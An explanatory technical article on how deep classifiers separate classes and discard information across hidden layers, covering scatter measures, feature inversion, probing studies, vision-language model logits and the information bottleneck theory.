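# Class separation in the hidden layers of deep classifiers, and its use in explaining their decisions

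## How a classifier turns an input into a class, layer by layer

A deep classifier is a neural network that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. It does this through a chain of layers. The first layer transforms the input, each later layer transforms the output of the one before it, and the last produces one score per class. The layers in between are called hidden layers. In a trained network, the classes usually become easier to tell apart from one hidden layer to the next, while details irrelevant to the class fade. Researchers measure this class separation to learn how such networks work. They also use it to choose a layer in which to compare inputs, because such comparisons can help explain a single decision. To explain an input's classification, they compare it with a reference sample, which is a training example or an average of several.

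### One image through a small network

LeNet is small enough to follow step by step. Yann LeCun and colleagues at AT&T Bell Labs developed it to recognize handwritten digits, and by 1998 its error rate on them was below 1%. The *LeNet* chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* presents a slightly simplified version that sorts the small greyscale pictures of clothing in Fashion-MNIST into ten classes.

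A picture of a sneaker enters the network as a grid of 28 × 28 brightness values, 784 numbers in all. The first layer is a convolution. A kernel, which is a 5 × 5 grid of weights, slides across the picture. At each position, the network multiplies each of the 25 pixels under the kernel by the corresponding weight, sums the products and adds a constant. This produces a new map of the picture, with high values wherever the pixels match the kernel's pattern. LeNet has six kernels in this layer, so it produces six maps. A sigmoid function then squeezes every value to between 0 and 1. This nonlinear step matters because a stack of purely linear layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer.

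A pooling layer then replaces each 2 × 2 block of a map with its average. This shrinks each map to a quarter of its size and makes it less sensitive to small shifts in the sneaker's position. After a second convolution and a second pooling step, the network joins the remaining values into one long vector and passes it through three fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input.

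| Stage | Shape of the output | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Input picture | 28 × 28 | 784 |
| First convolution and sigmoid | 6 maps of 28 × 28 | 4,704 |
| First pooling | 6 maps of 14 × 14 | 1,176 |
| Second convolution and sigmoid | 16 maps of 10 × 10 | 1,600 |
| Second pooling | 16 maps of 5 × 5 | 400 |
| First fully connected layer | vector | 120 |
| Second fully connected layer | vector | 84 |
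| Final linear classifier | one score per class | 10 |

The numbers a layer outputs are its activations, and the vector of all its activations for one input is that input's representation at that layer. The sneaker has a representation of 4,704 numbers after the first convolution and another of 84 numbers at the penultimate layer, which is the last hidden layer and feeds the final linear classifier. Some papers use "representation" only for the penultimate layer, but the idea applies to any layer. Each representation is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has activations, and all the sneakers in a dataset form a cloud of such points.

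Training sets the weights in the kernels. In LeNet's first layer, the kernels tend to fall into two groups. Some respond to brightness and reproduce the filled silhouette of the garment, while others respond along its left or right edge. Which kernels fall into each group varies between training runs.

Larger image networks follow the same general plan, but some of their operations differ. Those in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) use the rectified linear function, max(x, 0), instead of LeNet's sigmoid, and pool by taking the maximum of each neighbourhood rather than the average.

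### The final classifier and the loss

The last step is simple by comparison. For each class $j$ the final linear classifier has a weight vector $w_j$ and a constant $b_j$, and it computes a score, or logit, from the penultimate representation $h$:

$$o_j = w_j^\top h + b_j$$

The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression* works through a case with three classes. If the logits for cat, chicken and dog are 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3, their exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10, so the predicted class is chicken.

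Because each logit is a linear function of $h$, the boundaries between classes in the penultimate space are flat. The final classifier can therefore separate sneakers from ankle boots only if the earlier layers have placed their representations on opposite sides of a flat boundary. Representations that can be divided this way are called linearly separable.

Training requires a measure of how wrong the output is, usually the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37, if the picture above shows a chicken, and about 2.30 if it shows a dog. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would change the loss, and the training procedure moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. LeNet has 61,706 weights and constants to adjust.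 After 30 passes through the training pictures, the textbook's version classifies 88–90% of held-out pictures correctly.

Held-out data are examples that are not used to adjust the weights. They are needed because a network can fit its training examples without learning anything that carries over to new ones. In *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, Achille and Soatto (2017) show that an image network can reach high accuracy on training pictures with random labels, which it can only do by memorizing the labels. Training examples can also overstate how well the hidden layers separate classes. In *How deep is deep enough?*, Schilling, Metzner and colleagues (2019) trained networks of several depths on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and found that the classes were better separated on the training pictures than on the test pictures in every layer.

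The cross-entropy loss depends only on the output and the label. In the chicken example, its gradient with respect to the three logits is the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones: 0.21, −0.31 and 0.10. Backpropagation passes these three numbers back through the network, so a weight in an early layer changes only to improve the final output. No term in the loss measures whether the second layer groups the sneakers together. If it does, *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) says this happens "only as a by-product" of training.

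LeNet's training shows how indirect the connection is between the first layer and the loss. The slope of a sigmoid never exceeds 1/4, and four sigmoids lie between the first convolution and the loss, so together they scale the training signal that reaches the first layer by at most 1/256. Dive into Deep Learning reports that at a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) of 0.1, accuracy stayed near chance for the first two to four passes through the data, and that raising the rate to 2.0 fixed this. Some architectures have a more direct route, such as Inception v3, an image network from Google with an auxiliary branch partway up that contributes to training.

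Cross-entropy loss keeps falling after the network classifies an example correctly, because the loss is lower when the correct class has a probability of 0.99 than when it has 0.69. Training can therefore keep changing the representations long after the network classifies every training example correctly. In that late phase, the representations of examples in the same class nearly coincide at the penultimate layer. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) documented this state and named it neural collapse.

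### Class means and scatter

Measuring how well a layer separates the classes requires describing the clouds of points in numbers. The class mean is the average representation, at one layer, of all examples of a class. Within-class scatter is how far the representations spread around their own class mean, and between-class scatter is how far the class means spread around the overall mean. Schilling and colleagues interpret the centre of each cloud as the information relevant to the classification and the width of the cloud as the irrelevant part.

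Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination*, write the definitions as follows. Let $z_{k,i}$ be the representation of example $i$ of class $k$ at the chosen layer, with $K$ classes, $n_k$ examples in class $k$ and $N$ examples altogether. The class means and the overall mean are

$$\mu_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k} z_{k,i}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mu_k$$

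and the within-class and between-class scatter matrices are

$$\Sigma_W = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k}(z_{k,i}-\mu_k)(z_{k,i}-\mu_k)^\top$$

$$\Sigma_B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} n_k(\mu_k-\mu)(\mu_k-\mu)^\top$$

Each matrix's diagonal entries are the average squared spread along each coordinate, and the other entries show whether two coordinates vary together. These formulas assume classes of equal size. Other papers normalize slightly differently. For example, *Nearest Class-Center Simplification through Intermediate Layers* (2022) averages within each class first and then across classes, which gives the same result when the classes are equal in size.

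A toy layer with two activations is enough to see the formulas at work. Suppose it represents four pictures as these points:

- red circle: (0, 0)
- blue circle: (0, 2)
- red square: (6, 0)
- blue square: (6, 2)

Let the classes be the shapes. The mean of the circles is (0, 1), the mean of the squares is (6, 1), and the overall mean is (3, 1). Each point lies exactly 1 above or below its class mean and has no horizontal deviation. Each class mean lies 3 to the left or right of the overall mean and has no vertical deviation. The matrices are therefore

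$$\Sigma_W = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_B = \begin{pmatrix}9 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

The trace of each matrix, which is the sum of its diagonal, is 1 within the classes and 9 between them. Neither number means much alone, because making every activation ten times as large would make both traces a hundred times as large without changing the arrangement of the points. Measures of class separation therefore generally compare the two kinds of scatter.

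### Irrelevant to which labels?

The same four pictures can also be sorted by colour. The red pictures then have their mean at (3, 0) and the blue ones at (3, 2). The points have not moved, but the within-class and between-class scatter matrices are swapped, so the scatter is now 9 within the classes and 1 between them. A layer that separates shapes well can therefore separate colours badly, which means that class separation is a property of a representation together with a set of labels.

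A nuisance variable is a property of the input, such as position or lighting, that does not determine the class label in use. Colour, for example, is a nuisance variable when sorting by shape but the target when sorting by colour. Achille and Soatto use a stricter definition, under which a nuisance affects the input but is statistically independent of the label. Colour meets this definition in the toy set, since each shape occurs once in each colour. It would fail if most squares were red and most circles blue, because colour would then be a good clue to the shape, and a network could learn to sort shapes partly by colour. Achille and Soatto also prove that one can always describe an input as a function of its label and some nuisance independent of that label.

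Some design choices, such as convolution and pooling, make a network less sensitive to simple nuisances like small shifts. The network has to learn insensitivity to more complicated, dataset-specific nuisances through training.

### Information can only be lost along the way

Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from knowing another, usually measured in bits. A label that records only whether a picture contains a lion holds at most one bit. A label for ten equally common classes of clothing holds about 3.3 bits, so no layer of LeNet can carry more than that about the label, however many activations it has.

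A theorem called the data processing inequality governs how this quantity changes along a chain. Each layer receives its input only from the layer before it, so whatever it contains about the picture must already have been present there. Write $Y$ for the label, $X$ for the input and $T_1, T_2, \ldots$ for the representations at successive layers. Then

$$I(X;T_{k+1}) \le I(X;T_k) \quad\text{and}\quad I(Y;T_{k+1}) \le I(Y;T_k)$$

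where $I$ stands for mutual information. A later layer cannot hold more information than an earlier one, either about the input or about the label. LeNet's first convolution produces six times as many numbers as the picture has pixels, but it computes them all from the same 784 values and adds nothing to them.

The two sides are equal when a layer is invertible, meaning that one could reconstruct its input exactly from its output. Many layers are not invertible. For example, average pooling turns both a block with the values 0, 0, 4 and 4 and a block of four 2s into a 2, so later layers cannot distinguish the two blocks. *An Information-Theoretic View for Deep Learning* (2018) concludes that information about the input probably strictly decreases from layer to layer in most networks.

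The inequality holds only if the layers form a chain. In residual networks, skip connections carry a layer's input past the layer itself, so the individual layers may not form a chain, although the blocks they belong to still do. Published measurements also sometimes seem to violate the inequality. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) attributes this to the studies' use of estimates of mutual information, which can depend on incidental details such as the width of a layer.

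Linear classifiers can classify inputs more accurately from a trained network's later layers, even though those layers hold no more information than earlier ones. Alain and Bengio fitted linear probes, which are separate linear classifiers that leave the network unchanged, to the layers of ResNet-50, a residual network for photographs. The probes' error on held-out pictures fell from 99% at the raw pixels to 31% at the last block.

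Mutual information doesn't measure how hard information is to use. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and a printout of an image file's raw bytes. The printout contains more information, but a person could recognize the danger in time only from the photograph. An experiment in Dive into Deep Learning shows a similar effect in a network by rearranging the 784 pixels of every Fashion-MNIST picture in one fixed random order and retraining LeNet from scratch. The rearrangement is invertible, so the pictures contain exactly as much information about their labels as before, but accuracy drops from about 89–90% to 85–86% because each kernel now reads 25 pixels from scattered parts of the garment. Rearranging information can therefore make it harder for a given classifier to use, and a trained network may do the reverse, making it easier to use from layer to layer. It remains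 unclear how much information the later layers also discard, and whether they have to.

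## What later layers lose and what they keep

The data processing inequality allows a layer to lose information, but it does not specify how much or what is lost. Researchers have three main ways to find out. They can reconstruct the input from one layer's activations, measure how much they can disturb the input before those activations change, or train a probe to predict a particular nuisance variable. The results can differ for the same layer because each method uses a different definition of lost information.

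### Rebuilding the picture from one layer

Feature inversion means rebuilding an input from the activations it produced at one layer. In 2015, Aravindh Mahendran and Andrea Vedaldi did this by starting from random pixels and adjusting them until the activations at the chosen layer matched those of the original picture, with a penalty on unnatural-looking results. A year later, Alexey Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox trained a second network, a decoder, to turn activations back into pictures in a single pass.

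A decoder has to fill in whatever the layer has lost. If it is trained to minimize the squared difference between pixels, its best output is the average of all the pictures that fit the activations. For example, if a layer encodes that a picture shows a handbag with a handle, but not how dark the leather is, the decoder will draw every such handbag in the same medium grey. Any detail that varies among the matching pictures will be blurred.

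A blurry reconstruction is little evidence by itself that a layer has lost detail, because a weak decoder also produces blurry pictures. Schneider and Vlachos (2020), in *Explaining Neural Networks by Decoding Layer Activations*, designed ClaDec (classifier-decoder) to address this problem. They freeze a trained classifier, take its activations at one layer and train a decoder to reconstruct the pictures from them. They also build a reference autoencoder with the same architecture, but train its encoder and decoder together, without labels, to reproduce the pictures. The reference shows how well this kind of decoder can reconstruct pictures when the encoder is trained for that purpose. A missing detail can therefore be attributed to the classifier only if the reference preserves it.

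For the handbags in Fashion-MNIST, neither version reproduces fine surface texture, so the decoder could be causing that loss. The reference does reproduce the grey tones, but the decoder working from the classifier's activations does not, and it also gives the bags a more standard shape.

The four toy pictures from the previous section, with shape on the horizontal axis (0 or 6) and colour on the vertical (0 or 2), show why a classifier makes a poor encoder even when it classifies perfectly. Suppose a linear encoder can pass on only one number. An autoencoder passes on the horizontal coordinate, because the pictures differ most along it. Its decoder sets the vertical coordinate to the average, 1, for a squared error of 1 per picture. A classifier trained on colour passes on the vertical coordinate instead, because its task requires only colour. The decoder then gets the colour exactly right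 but places every picture at 3 on the horizontal axis, for a squared error of 9 per picture.

Schneider and Vlachos (2022) measured both effects layer by layer in *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts*. They also trained new classifiers on the redrawn pictures to see how much class information remained. The results below are for VGG-11, a plain chain of convolutions, on Fashion-MNIST.

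| Layer | Error, from classifier | Error, from reference | New classifier's accuracy, from classifier | New classifier's accuracy, from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth from last | 0.038 | 0.002 | 92.7% | 91.5% |
| Fourth from last | 0.042 | 0.003 | 92.5% | 91.7% |
| Third from last | 0.062 | 0.013 | 92.0% | 91.9% |
| Penultimate | 0.109 | 0.017 | 91.8% | 92.1% |
| Logits | 0.240 | 0.038 | 90.5% | 91.7% |

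The gap between the two errors grows from 0.036 to about 0.2, so the classifier loses more of the picture with depth than the decoder's limits can explain. In the earlier layers, the less faithful pictures were still slightly better for training a new classifier. That advantage was larger on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, where it lasted up to the penultimate layer (41% against 37%). At the logits, the advantage reversed on both datasets.

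ResNet-10, which has skip connections, behaved differently on Fashion-MNIST. The gap was only 0.022 at the penultimate layer, then jumped to 0.116 at the logits. The decoder's error fell from 0.017 at the fourth layer from the end to 0.007 at the third, although a later layer cannot hold more information about the picture than an earlier one. The difference must come from how well each decoder used its input. A reconstruction error is therefore an upper limit on what a layer has lost, and a better decoder might lower it.

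Individual pictures show what kind of detail is lost. In one example from Schneider and Vlachos, the network misclassified a sandal. By the third-to-last layer, the sandal's openings had closed and it looked like a sneaker, while the reference still showed a sandal. The openings remained in a sandal that the network classified correctly. On CIFAR-100, a palm tree on a beach kept its blue sky to the last layer, but the sand turned into greenery. These are judgments by eye, and the decoder may have added the greenery because the training pictures of trees contain a lot of it.

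In *What do Deep Networks Like to See?*, Palacio, Folz and colleagues studied which information in an image a classifier uses. They trained an autoencoder on about 92 million photographs, placed it in front of a frozen classifier and adjusted the autoencoder's decoder to help that classifier, so the autoencoder could drop whatever the classifier didn't need. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, was 74.0% on the original pictures, 71.2% with the unadjusted autoencoder and 74.9% with the adjusted one.

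Pictures adjusted for one network did not necessarily suit another. On pictures adjusted for AlexNet, an early image network, AlexNet had an accuracy of 56% and Inception v3 had 54%, but ResNet-50 had only 9% and VGG-16 only 1%. The autoencoder also added a pink hue and a checkerboard pattern, which may be why VGG-16 failed, so these results don't necessarily mean that AlexNet ignores information that VGG-16 relies on.

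### Disturbing the input until the layer reacts

Another approach needs no decoder. If a layer has discarded a pixel, changing that pixel should not change the layer's activations. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2019) based a measure on this in *Quantification and Analysis of Layer-wise and Pixel-wise Information Discarding*, called computational information discarding (CID). They add random noise to every pixel at once and look for the largest amounts that keep the layer's activations within a fixed distance of their original values.

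Let $\sigma_i$ be the standard deviation of the noise on pixel $i$, $f$ the layer's activations for the original picture and $f'$ its activations for the noisy one. The method solves, approximately,

$$\max_{\sigma_1,\ldots,\sigma_n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f'-f\rVert^2 \approx \beta\,\delta_f^2$$

Here $\beta$ is a small constant and $\delta_f^2$ is the layer's general sensitivity to tiny amounts of noise. Dividing by that sensitivity makes layers comparable, since otherwise a layer with large activations would seem to react more strongly to everything. The CID of a pixel is the entropy of the noise on it, which equals $\log \sigma_i$ plus a constant.

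Suppose a layer computes a single number, $4a + b$, from two pixels. Noise on $a$ has four times the effect of the same noise on $b$, and at the optimum each pixel causes half of the permitted change. Pixel $b$ can therefore carry noise with four times the standard deviation of the noise on $a$, so its CID is higher by log 4, or about 1.39. If $b$ had a weight of zero, it could carry unlimited noise and its CID would be infinite.

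Even then, $b$ might not be lost. A pixel in the middle of a white wall has the same colour as its neighbours, so a decoder could restore it from them. Ma and colleagues therefore also train a decoder and measure the entropy of its output under the noise, which they call reconstruction uncertainty. The two measures can also differ in the other direction. A layer that sums all the pixels uses every one of them, but nobody could recover any single pixel from the total.

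Ma and colleagues found that CID rises with depth and that deeper networks discard more than shallow ones. In networks trained to tell bird species apart, CID rose most steeply in the last few layers, which are fully connected. They also compared the average discarding outside the bird with the average inside it. In the low layers, VGG networks took in more of the background than AlexNet did, but in the high layers they concentrated more on the bird. More accurate networks also usually concentrated more on the bird.

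As a control in the same study, Ma and colleagues trained some networks to reproduce their input instead of classifying it. Their CID curves were similar to those of the classifiers. Rising CID is therefore not specific to classification, and it doesn't by itself show that classifiers discard background because they don't need it. Discarding more of the background than of the bird is more specific to classification, but only when the task doesn't depend on the background.

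The training target still has some effect on how much information a network discards. AlexNet discarded less when Ma and colleagues trained it to imitate a larger network, a technique called knowledge distillation, than when they trained it in the ordinary way.

CID also describes only how a layer responds to images very close to the original. The permitted change is tiny ($\beta$ is 0.00015), and the noise on each pixel is independent of the noise on the others. Moving an object across the frame changes many pixels together, so a layer could be insensitive to the noise yet respond strongly to the move.

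### Reading nuisance variables at each depth

Training a linear probe to predict a nuisance variable instead of the class directly tests whether a layer keeps information about that variable. If the probe's accuracy is above chance, a linear classifier can still read the variable from that layer.

The earliest influential result of this kind went against the idea that nuisance properties fade in later layers. In *Explicit information for category-orthogonal object properties increases along the ventral stream*, Hong, Yamins and colleagues (2016) studied the chain of areas in the primate brain that handles object recognition. They tested properties that do not determine an object's category, including position, size, pose, perimeter and aspect ratio. Linear decoders read these properties better from the later areas than from the earlier ones. In the inferior temporal cortex, at the end of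 the chain, the decoders were as accurate as human observers. A hierarchical neural network model reproduced this pattern.

Training on objects does not seem to reverse this in the brain. *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex* compared macaques with and without this training and found more decodable information about position and size after training, with an increase of 20.5% for vertical position.

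A visual system can recognize an object despite changes in a property, such as its position in the frame, and still represent that property. For example, representations of sneakers can all lie on one side of a flat boundary while spreading out along it according to the sneakers' position. *A Balanced Comparison of Object Invariances in Monkey IT Neurons* reports that tolerance to changes in size and position appears earlier in the visual response than tolerance to changes in rotation and viewpoint, and that deep networks show an analogous order.

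Studies using brains and photographs do not control whether a property is really irrelevant. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) therefore generated pictures that independently combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to classify the pictures by one of these features, then fitted linear probes for all three to the upper layers. For comparison, they used untrained copies of the networks with random weights.

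Probes could already decode a good deal from the untrained networks. In AlexNet, a probe on the last convolutional layer read colour perfectly. In a second dataset, where many copies of a small letter formed one large letter, probes on that layer identified either letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% by chance. The figure for untrained ResNet-50 was about 25%. Accuracy then declined through AlexNet's fully connected layers, even without training.

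Training raised the accuracy for the target feature wherever it was not already perfect. It lowered the accuracy for the two irrelevant features, but not to chance. The irrelevant features remained easiest to read at AlexNet's last convolutional layer and declined from there, as they had before training. So at least two things contribute to the decline with depth, training for the task and the structure of the network. Layer width may also matter, because Hermann and Lampinen had narrowed AlexNet's first two fully connected layers to 29 units each for the shape, texture and colour task. They left the effect of that choice to later work.

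Training did not always preserve relevant features either. When shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, the networks favoured colour, and at some layers of AlexNet shape became harder to read than in the untrained network. Between shape and texture, they favoured shape. In both cases, they favoured the feature that a probe could read more easily before training. When a second feature predicted the target only partly, training usually suppressed it or left it unchanged. It became slightly easier to read only when it matched the target 90% of the time.

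These experiments compare networks before and after training, mostly at the upper layers. In *An image-computable model of speeded decision-making*, Jaffe, Santiago-Reyes and colleagues (2024) followed irrelevant features through every layer. Their pictures came from an online game in which players indicate the direction of a central bird and ignore the surrounding birds, called flankers. The flock's formation and position on the screen also vary. They fitted a separate network, with six convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, to the choices and response times of each of 75 players.

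Linear decoders could barely read the central bird's direction from the first layer, with 27% accuracy compared with 25% by chance. From the fourth layer they reached at least 97%. The flankers' direction and the flock's formation became easier to read up to the middle layers and then harder. Position became easier to read up to the second-to-last layer and only slightly harder at the last one.

The early layers therefore made information easier to decode linearly, whether or not the task required it. The later fall was only partial, perhaps because these networks had to imitate human players, who respond more slowly and make more mistakes when the flankers point the wrong way. The flankers were therefore relevant to what the networks had to predict.

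### Yes/no questions to vision-language models

All the networks so far have one fixed task. A vision-language model instead takes a picture and a written question, and produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A yes/no question temporarily makes it a two-class classifier. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) used this in *What do your logits know?* to find out how much information about a picture remains as the model computes a yes/no answer.

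Researchers at Apple tested Qwen3-VL-8B, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and LLaVA-7B. They asked each model "is there a … in the image?" and requested a one-word reply. Some pictures came from CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes with three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders in different colours, sizes and materials. Others were everyday photographs from MSCOCO. The researchers also added blur or random noise to the pictures, which tended to change the answer from yes to no.

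They then trained probes on three kinds of data from the moment when the model produces its answer:

- the hidden state at each layer, also called the residual stream because every layer adds its output to a running vector
- tuned-lens projections, which use a learned linear map to translate the hidden state at each layer into the logits it would produce if processing ended there
- the highest logits from the final layer, in lists of different lengths

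The table gives the accuracies for Qwen3-VL-8B. The last column uses twice as many logits as the model has layers, to match the number of values in the lens projections for two tokens.

| Property | Chance | Best hidden state | Lens projections, two tokens | Top two logits | Longer list of logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of noise | 33% | 100% | 100% | 37% | 98% |
| Size of the object in question | 50% | 89% | 81% | 56% | 81% |
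| Colour of the object in question | 12% | 85% | 62% | 14% | 85% |
| Position of the object in question (3 × 3 grid) | 11% | 37% | 21% | 11% | 25% |
| Person in the photograph, not asked about | 50% | 94% | 75% | 50% | 73% |

Almost everything in the table is readable from the hidden states. An intermediate layer was always best for this, but the last layer was usually about as good, so little information is lost along the residual stream. Keeping only the two logits for yes and no causes a sharp loss, but keeping a longer list of logits restores most of the information. The model computes one logit for every token in its vocabulary, far more than the number of activations in the hidden state, so the full list need not lose much.

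The colour figures may partly reflect the question's wording, because the question often names the object's colour, as in "is there a blue cylinder", and a probe could pick up the word instead of the picture. The question always names the shape, so the near-perfect results for shape are weak evidence about vision. Fedzechkina and colleagues separated the attributes that the question mentioned from those it didn't. Probes predicted the mentioned attributes more accurately, but they also predicted the unmentioned ones well above chance from fairly short lists of logits.

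The paper also overstates some of its results. It describes accuracy from the hidden states as close to perfect for every property except position, but for Qwen3-VL-8B, the accuracies for four attributes of the background objects were 87%, 83%, 67% and 65%, where chance is 50%. The other two models did no better on any of the four. The paper also reports high accuracy on noise from the top two logits, but their accuracy for the type of noise was only 37% to 51% across the three models.

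The result matters in practice because many companies let users see the top 20 logits for each answer. Probes given only these logits from Qwen3-VL-8B still identified the object's colour 37% to 48% of the time, depending on the set-up. They did much worse on people in photographs, at 52% to 58%. Someone who sends a picture with an unrelated question might reveal something about its contents to anyone who can see the logits.

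### Which properties fade, and where

The evidence does not support a single rule that nuisance variables disappear with depth. It does show some regularities:

| Kind of network | What fades | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet and VGG-11 | Grey tones and unusual shapes; irrelevant colour, shape or texture, mainly in the fully connected layers | Irrelevant features stay above chance |
| Convolutional networks fitted to game players | Flanker direction and formation, after the middle layers | Position, with a slight drop at the last layer |
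| ResNet-10 and ResNet-50 | Picture detail, mostly at the logits (ResNet-10); irrelevant features near the end (ResNet-50) | Most picture detail up to the penultimate layer (ResNet-10) |
| Vision-language models | Most details, if only two logits remain | Nearly all tested properties of the object in question, in the hidden states |

Skip connections, the training task and narrow layers could each help explain the difference between the first row and the last. Skip connections carry a layer's input forward unchanged, but ResNet-50 has them too, and training still suppressed irrelevant features there. The vision-language models' training prepares them for any question about a picture, so the colour of a background cube is irrelevant only to the question at hand. None of these studies varied the three factors separately, so they don't show how much each contributes.

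Position is the nuisance variable that persists most in the convolutional networks and in the visual cortex. This is surprising because pooling makes a network less sensitive to small shifts. In the vision-language models, however, position was the hardest property of the queried object for probes to read, even from the best hidden state. The probes used only hidden states from the moment of answering, so position may have been easier to read elsewhere in the model.

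### Decodable is not the same as used

A successful probe shows that a property can be read from a layer, but not that the rest of the network uses it. In the yes/no experiments, noise was readable, and adding it changed the answers. Fedzechkina and colleagues describe many of the other readable properties as having no practical effect on the probability of a yes.

The toy layer shows how this can happen. Colour lies on the vertical axis, and a probe can read it perfectly. But a final classifier that sorts by shape has weights only on the horizontal axis. Because the two axes are at right angles, moving a picture up or down doesn't change its logits, so colour has no influence on the classification.

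Jaffe and colleagues found evidence of such an arrangement in their 75 networks. They found no layer in which networks whose flankers' direction was easier to decode also made more mistakes because of the flankers, although they had expected this relationship. They then measured the angle between the directions that encode the central bird and those that encode the flankers. The closer this was to a right angle, the fewer extra mistakes the network made when the flankers pointed the wrong way. This held in every layer from the fourth convolutional layer onwards.

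A second set of 75 networks, trained only to give the correct answer, supports the same account. Flankers did not reduce their accuracy, even though decoders could read the flankers' direction from the last two convolutional layers about as well as in the networks fitted to people. The angle was closer to 90 degrees than in the fitted networks. This is still a correlation between networks, since the researchers did not rotate the directions inside one network to see whether its mistakes changed.

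Hermann and Lampinen tested more directly whether a network uses a feature, by breaking the link between the feature and the label in the test data and checking whether accuracy fell. The inputs in this experiment were strings of 32 binary digits. Half of each string carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer could extract, and the other half carried a difficult one that required a nonlinear computation. The network relied on the easy feature even when it agreed with the label only 80% of the time and the difficult one agreed 90% of the time.

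Probes could read the easy feature from the last hidden layer even when it was unrelated to the label and of no use to the network. They could read the difficult feature reliably only when the network was using it. A successful probe is therefore weaker evidence that the network uses a property when that property is simple, such as colour, than when it is hard to compute.

The distinction also matters for comparing inputs. In the toy layer, the final classifier ignores the vertical axis, but the ordinary distance between two points includes it. Two pictures can therefore be neighbours in a hidden layer partly because they share a property that had no effect on the decision.

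## Whether a classifier has to discard information

At least one kind of network classifies photographs well without discarding any information before its final step, though many classifiers do lose some along the way. One influential theory holds that deep networks work on new inputs because of this loss. According to the theory, a good layer keeps the information about the label and discards the rest, and training pushes every layer towards that state. Later experiments contradict much of this account.

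### The information bottleneck

The theory builds on a method from 1999, the information bottleneck, which defines the best summary of an input for predicting something else. Let $X$ be the input, $Y$ the label and $T$ the summary. The method looks for the $T$ that minimizes

$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information. Each bit that $T$ holds about the input costs one unit, and each bit about the label earns $\beta$ units.

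Suppose there are eight equally likely inputs, four in each of two classes. Identifying an input takes 3 bits, and identifying its class takes 1 bit. A summary that keeps everything has a score of $3-\beta$, one that keeps only the class has a score of $1-\beta$, and one that keeps nothing has a score of 0. Lower scores are better, so keeping only the class is always better than keeping everything, and it is better than keeping nothing when $\beta$ exceeds 1.

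Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proposed treating each hidden layer as such a summary. They argued that compression is necessary for generalization, meaning good performance on new inputs. Their argument starts from the fact that a network learns from a limited number of examples, $n$. The information that a layer appears to hold about the label in those examples can exceed the true amount by a margin of order

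$$\frac{K\,|\mathcal{Y}|}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad K \approx 2^{I(X;T)}$$

where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of classes and $K$ is roughly the number of inputs that the layer can tell apart. One extra bit about the input doubles $K$, so the network needs four times as many examples for the same guarantee. Raw pixels hold so many bits that the guarantee is worthless for them.

This does not prove that compression is necessary, because the margin gives only a worst-case guarantee. A layer without a useful guarantee may still classify well in practice.

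*Caveats for information bottleneck* (2018) raises a separate problem. When the input fully determines the label, as it nearly does in most image classification, there is no strict trade-off between compression and prediction. In the example above, successive layers could hold 3 bits about the input, then 2, then 1, while each still holds the full bit about the label. The last of these layers scores best on the objective, but its predictions need not be better.

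### A compression phase in a small network

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, looked for compression during training. They trained a network to sort strings of 12 binary digits, of which there are only 4,096, into two classes. The network had a few narrow, fully connected layers, from 12 units down to 2. The hidden units used the tanh function, an S-shaped curve that maps every value to between −1 and 1.

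To estimate mutual information, they divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and treated activations in the same bin as identical. They then counted how often each combination of bins occurred with each input and label. They repeated this throughout training for 50 networks with different random starting weights.

The layers gained information about the label during the first few hundred passes through the data. Over the next thousands of passes, their estimated information about the input fell. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this second period the compression phase and suggested that it largely explains why deep networks don't overfit.

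They attributed it to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, the usual training procedure, which calculates each adjustment of the weights from a small random batch of examples. Once the network fits most examples, the average adjustment becomes small compared with how much the adjustments vary between batches, and the weights change almost at random. In their account, these random changes erase details of the input that are unnecessary for a low training error.

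In their own experiments, when the network was trained on only 5% of the inputs, the compression phase also removed a good deal of information about the label. Compression therefore did not reliably remove only irrelevant information.

### What binned estimates measure

The bins mattered more than they seemed to. Tanh never gives the same output for two different values, so in a network without random noise, two different inputs almost never produce exactly the same activations. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) point out in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that every hidden layer of such a network holds complete information about which of the 4,096 inputs it received. The true value is therefore 12 bits both before and after training, with no compression phase.

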